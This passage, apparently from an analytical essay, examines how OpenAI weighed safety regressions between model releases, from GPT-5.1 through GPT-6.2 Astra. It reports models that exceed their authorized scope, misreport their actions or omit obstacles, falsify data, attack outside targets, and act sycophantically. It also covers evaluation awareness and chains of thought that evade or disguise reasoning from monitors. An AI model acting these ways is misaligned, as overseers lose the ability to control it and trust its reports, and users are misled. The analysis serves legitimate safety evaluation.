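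Whether a loss of this size is acceptable depends on the kind of margin. If each new model had been required to keep at least half of the 69.3-point gain from the October update, a regression of almost 35 points would have been allowed, and GPT-5.1 Instant would have passed easily. It would have failed under a relative margin of 1.2, because its measured rate was 2.1 times the October rate. OpenAI did not state either margin.

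The company also had early results from A/B tests, which did not always agree with the prepared tests:

- For mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant looked slightly better than the October version in use, with low statistical confidence.
- For emotional reliance, it looked worse in both kinds of test, again with low confidence in the A/B result.
- GPT-5.1 Thinking looked worse on emotional reliance in the prepared test, where its failure rate rose from 18.8 to 21.5 percent, but better in use, with high confidence.

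OpenAI explains that these measurements have wide error bars because undesired responses are rare in ordinary traffic and the A/B tests are small. It released both models and said it would keep investigating. A rule set in advance would have specified which kind of evidence counts when the two disagree, and what to do when both point to a regression but one is uncertain.

### What GPT-6 Astra gained and lost

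The strongest comparison in the GPT-6 card uses 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had earlier given to its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continue every task with simulated tools, and an automated monitor graded any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above and Sol 73 times.

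Even if no task produced a flag for both models, the 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 11 fewer flags per 10,000 tasks for Astra. Astra would therefore have passed a non-inferiority test at any margin, if the tasks were independent and the monitor worked equally well on both models.

The second condition is doubtful because the monitor judged the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra's are less likely to contain incriminating information. Assuming no false alarms, if the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's serious cases but only 37 percent of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. OpenAI found the clearest evasion when it instructed Astra to avoid detection, so the difference in detection rates may be much smaller on ordinary tasks.

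Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. The reduction in serious flags was still about 57 percent after excluding tasks on which either model voiced a suspicion, which suggests that voiced suspicions do not explain the reduction. Flags for searching for credentials became more frequent, even though the total fell.

The reference model may also have made Astra's improvement look larger. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, and OpenAI released it anyway. Some of Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore only reverse that earlier decline. Including GPT-5.5 in the comparison would show how much.

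OpenAI is most explicit about accepting a loss in monitorability. It describes a substantial decrease and says it takes the trend very seriously, but explains that Astra's better record of respecting restrictions made OpenAI confident in releasing the model. This trade of one safety property for another is harder to assess than accepting more flattery in return for better coding, because some of the evidence that Astra respects restrictions better depends on monitorability.

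One component of monitorability has declined over several releases. OpenAI tested how often models can follow instructions about the form or content of their own chain of thought, such as alternating uppercase and lowercase letters. A model that can do this could also disguise its reasoning. For chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, the success rate was 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI warns that similar losses in future generations would soon leave it much less able to detect many kinds of misbehavior. It does not give a success rate at which it would stop a release.

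Two outside groups tested Astra before the launch. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra often said it suspected it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. Tests with explicit limits therefore do not show that Astra will infer a limit the instructions leave out.

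Later revisions to the card show how easily measurements can change. On September 22, almost three weeks after the launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the test. It also slightly updated its alignment tests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer 5 percent of the time on the original version and 7.3 percent on the new one. The model had not changed, but the 2.3-point difference is larger than the 2-point margin in the praise example. OpenAI retested Astra on the new version, so the comparison between the two models is still fair.

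### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It misreported its actions in some tests and tended to exceed its authorized task without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations.

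Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Boston 25 News (2026) quoted Jain describing the difficulty as finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness".

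Because of this trade-off, a release gate that limits only scope violations could pass a model that gives up too easily. A model that stops at every obstacle will seldom exceed its authorization, just as a model that declines most questions will seldom hallucinate. The developer also needs a limit on unfinished tasks, or a stated rate for trading one fault against the other. Jain's remarks establish that the trade-off exists but not its rate.

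Jain also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reports its work to users, and that the bar for models shipped to users is extremely high. The public accounts are consistent with the bar being a ceiling on the rate of each behavior, a limit on how much worse the model may be than its predecessor, or an overall judgment by senior staff. They include no rates, sample sizes or intervals, and do not show whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results.

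The decision is therefore clear evidence that OpenAI measured regressions and judged them unacceptable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used a numerical rule to decide. It also doesn't show who had the burden of proof, because the tests showed the model doing worse, and an ordinary test for regressions might have blocked it too.

After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block a new model from internal use. The GPT-6 card describes these tests but gives no thresholds. OpenAI has also paused a model in response to problems its tests did not catch. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company paused access to an internal model built for long tasks after staff encountered failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI wrote new tests based on those failures before restoring limited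 access.

### Similar regressions, different decisions

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although it went beyond users' intentions more than GPT-5.5 did, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for exceeding its scope. Astra's regression may have been larger or more serious. OpenAI may also have become stricter after the Hugging Face attack, or Astra's additional problem with honesty may have been the deciding factor. Any of these could justify the difference, but outsiders can't check them without the measured rates and the standard OpenAI applied to each release decision.

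OpenAI planned to train GPT-6.1's underlying model further instead of discarding it, according to Asianet Newsable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1. The new system card, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra is the right reference because it was the last Astra model OpenAI had released, and a comparison with the rejected GPT-6.1 would have been much easier to pass.

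OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Honesty in reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. OpenAI had also measured regressions in jailbreak resistance and responded by adjusting when the model refuses high-risk requests. thezvi describes this adjustment as a partial remedy.

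Omitting an obstacle also misleads users, for example when a report says that a task is finished but not that one step failed. The omission may be less serious than misreporting an action, and the new regression may be smaller than the one that stopped GPT-6.1. A published margin for misleading reports would have let readers check whether both decisions followed the same standard.

### Are newer models less sycophantic?

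Since withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI has reported large improvements in sycophancy and in conversations with people in distress:

- GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor, according to an account by Digital Trends of a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026.
- The October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant reduced responses that fell short of the desired behavior in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*.
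- Experts found 52 percent fewer undesired responses about suicide and self-harm from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and 42 percent fewer about emotional reliance. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports that more than 170 clinicians took part in the wider project and received over 1,800 model responses.
- Newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99 percent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model, as Digital Trends also reports.

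All four results are in the same direction, and the expert ratings do not depend on an automated grader. The percentages are not comparable because the models, prompts and graders differ. They are also relative reductions, so they do not show how common the behavior remains.

Independent researchers have found improvements too. According to Digital Trends, a study involving City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to endorse possible delusions or make users unhealthily dependent on it. Digital Trends gives no rates or sample sizes for either study, so its account doesn't show how large the improvements were.

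These findings make it more credible that OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-4o, but they do not show that each update was non-inferior to the one before. GPT-4o is also an easy reference to beat on sycophancy, because it was known for being sycophantic. Progress was not steady either. On mental health and emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant was far better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant but worse than the October version it replaced.

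A better new model helps only the people who use it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* recounts that OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 but restored the old model for paying subscribers after users objected. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, when by its own figures only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still have been hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them valued the model for the same emotional closeness that had harmed others.
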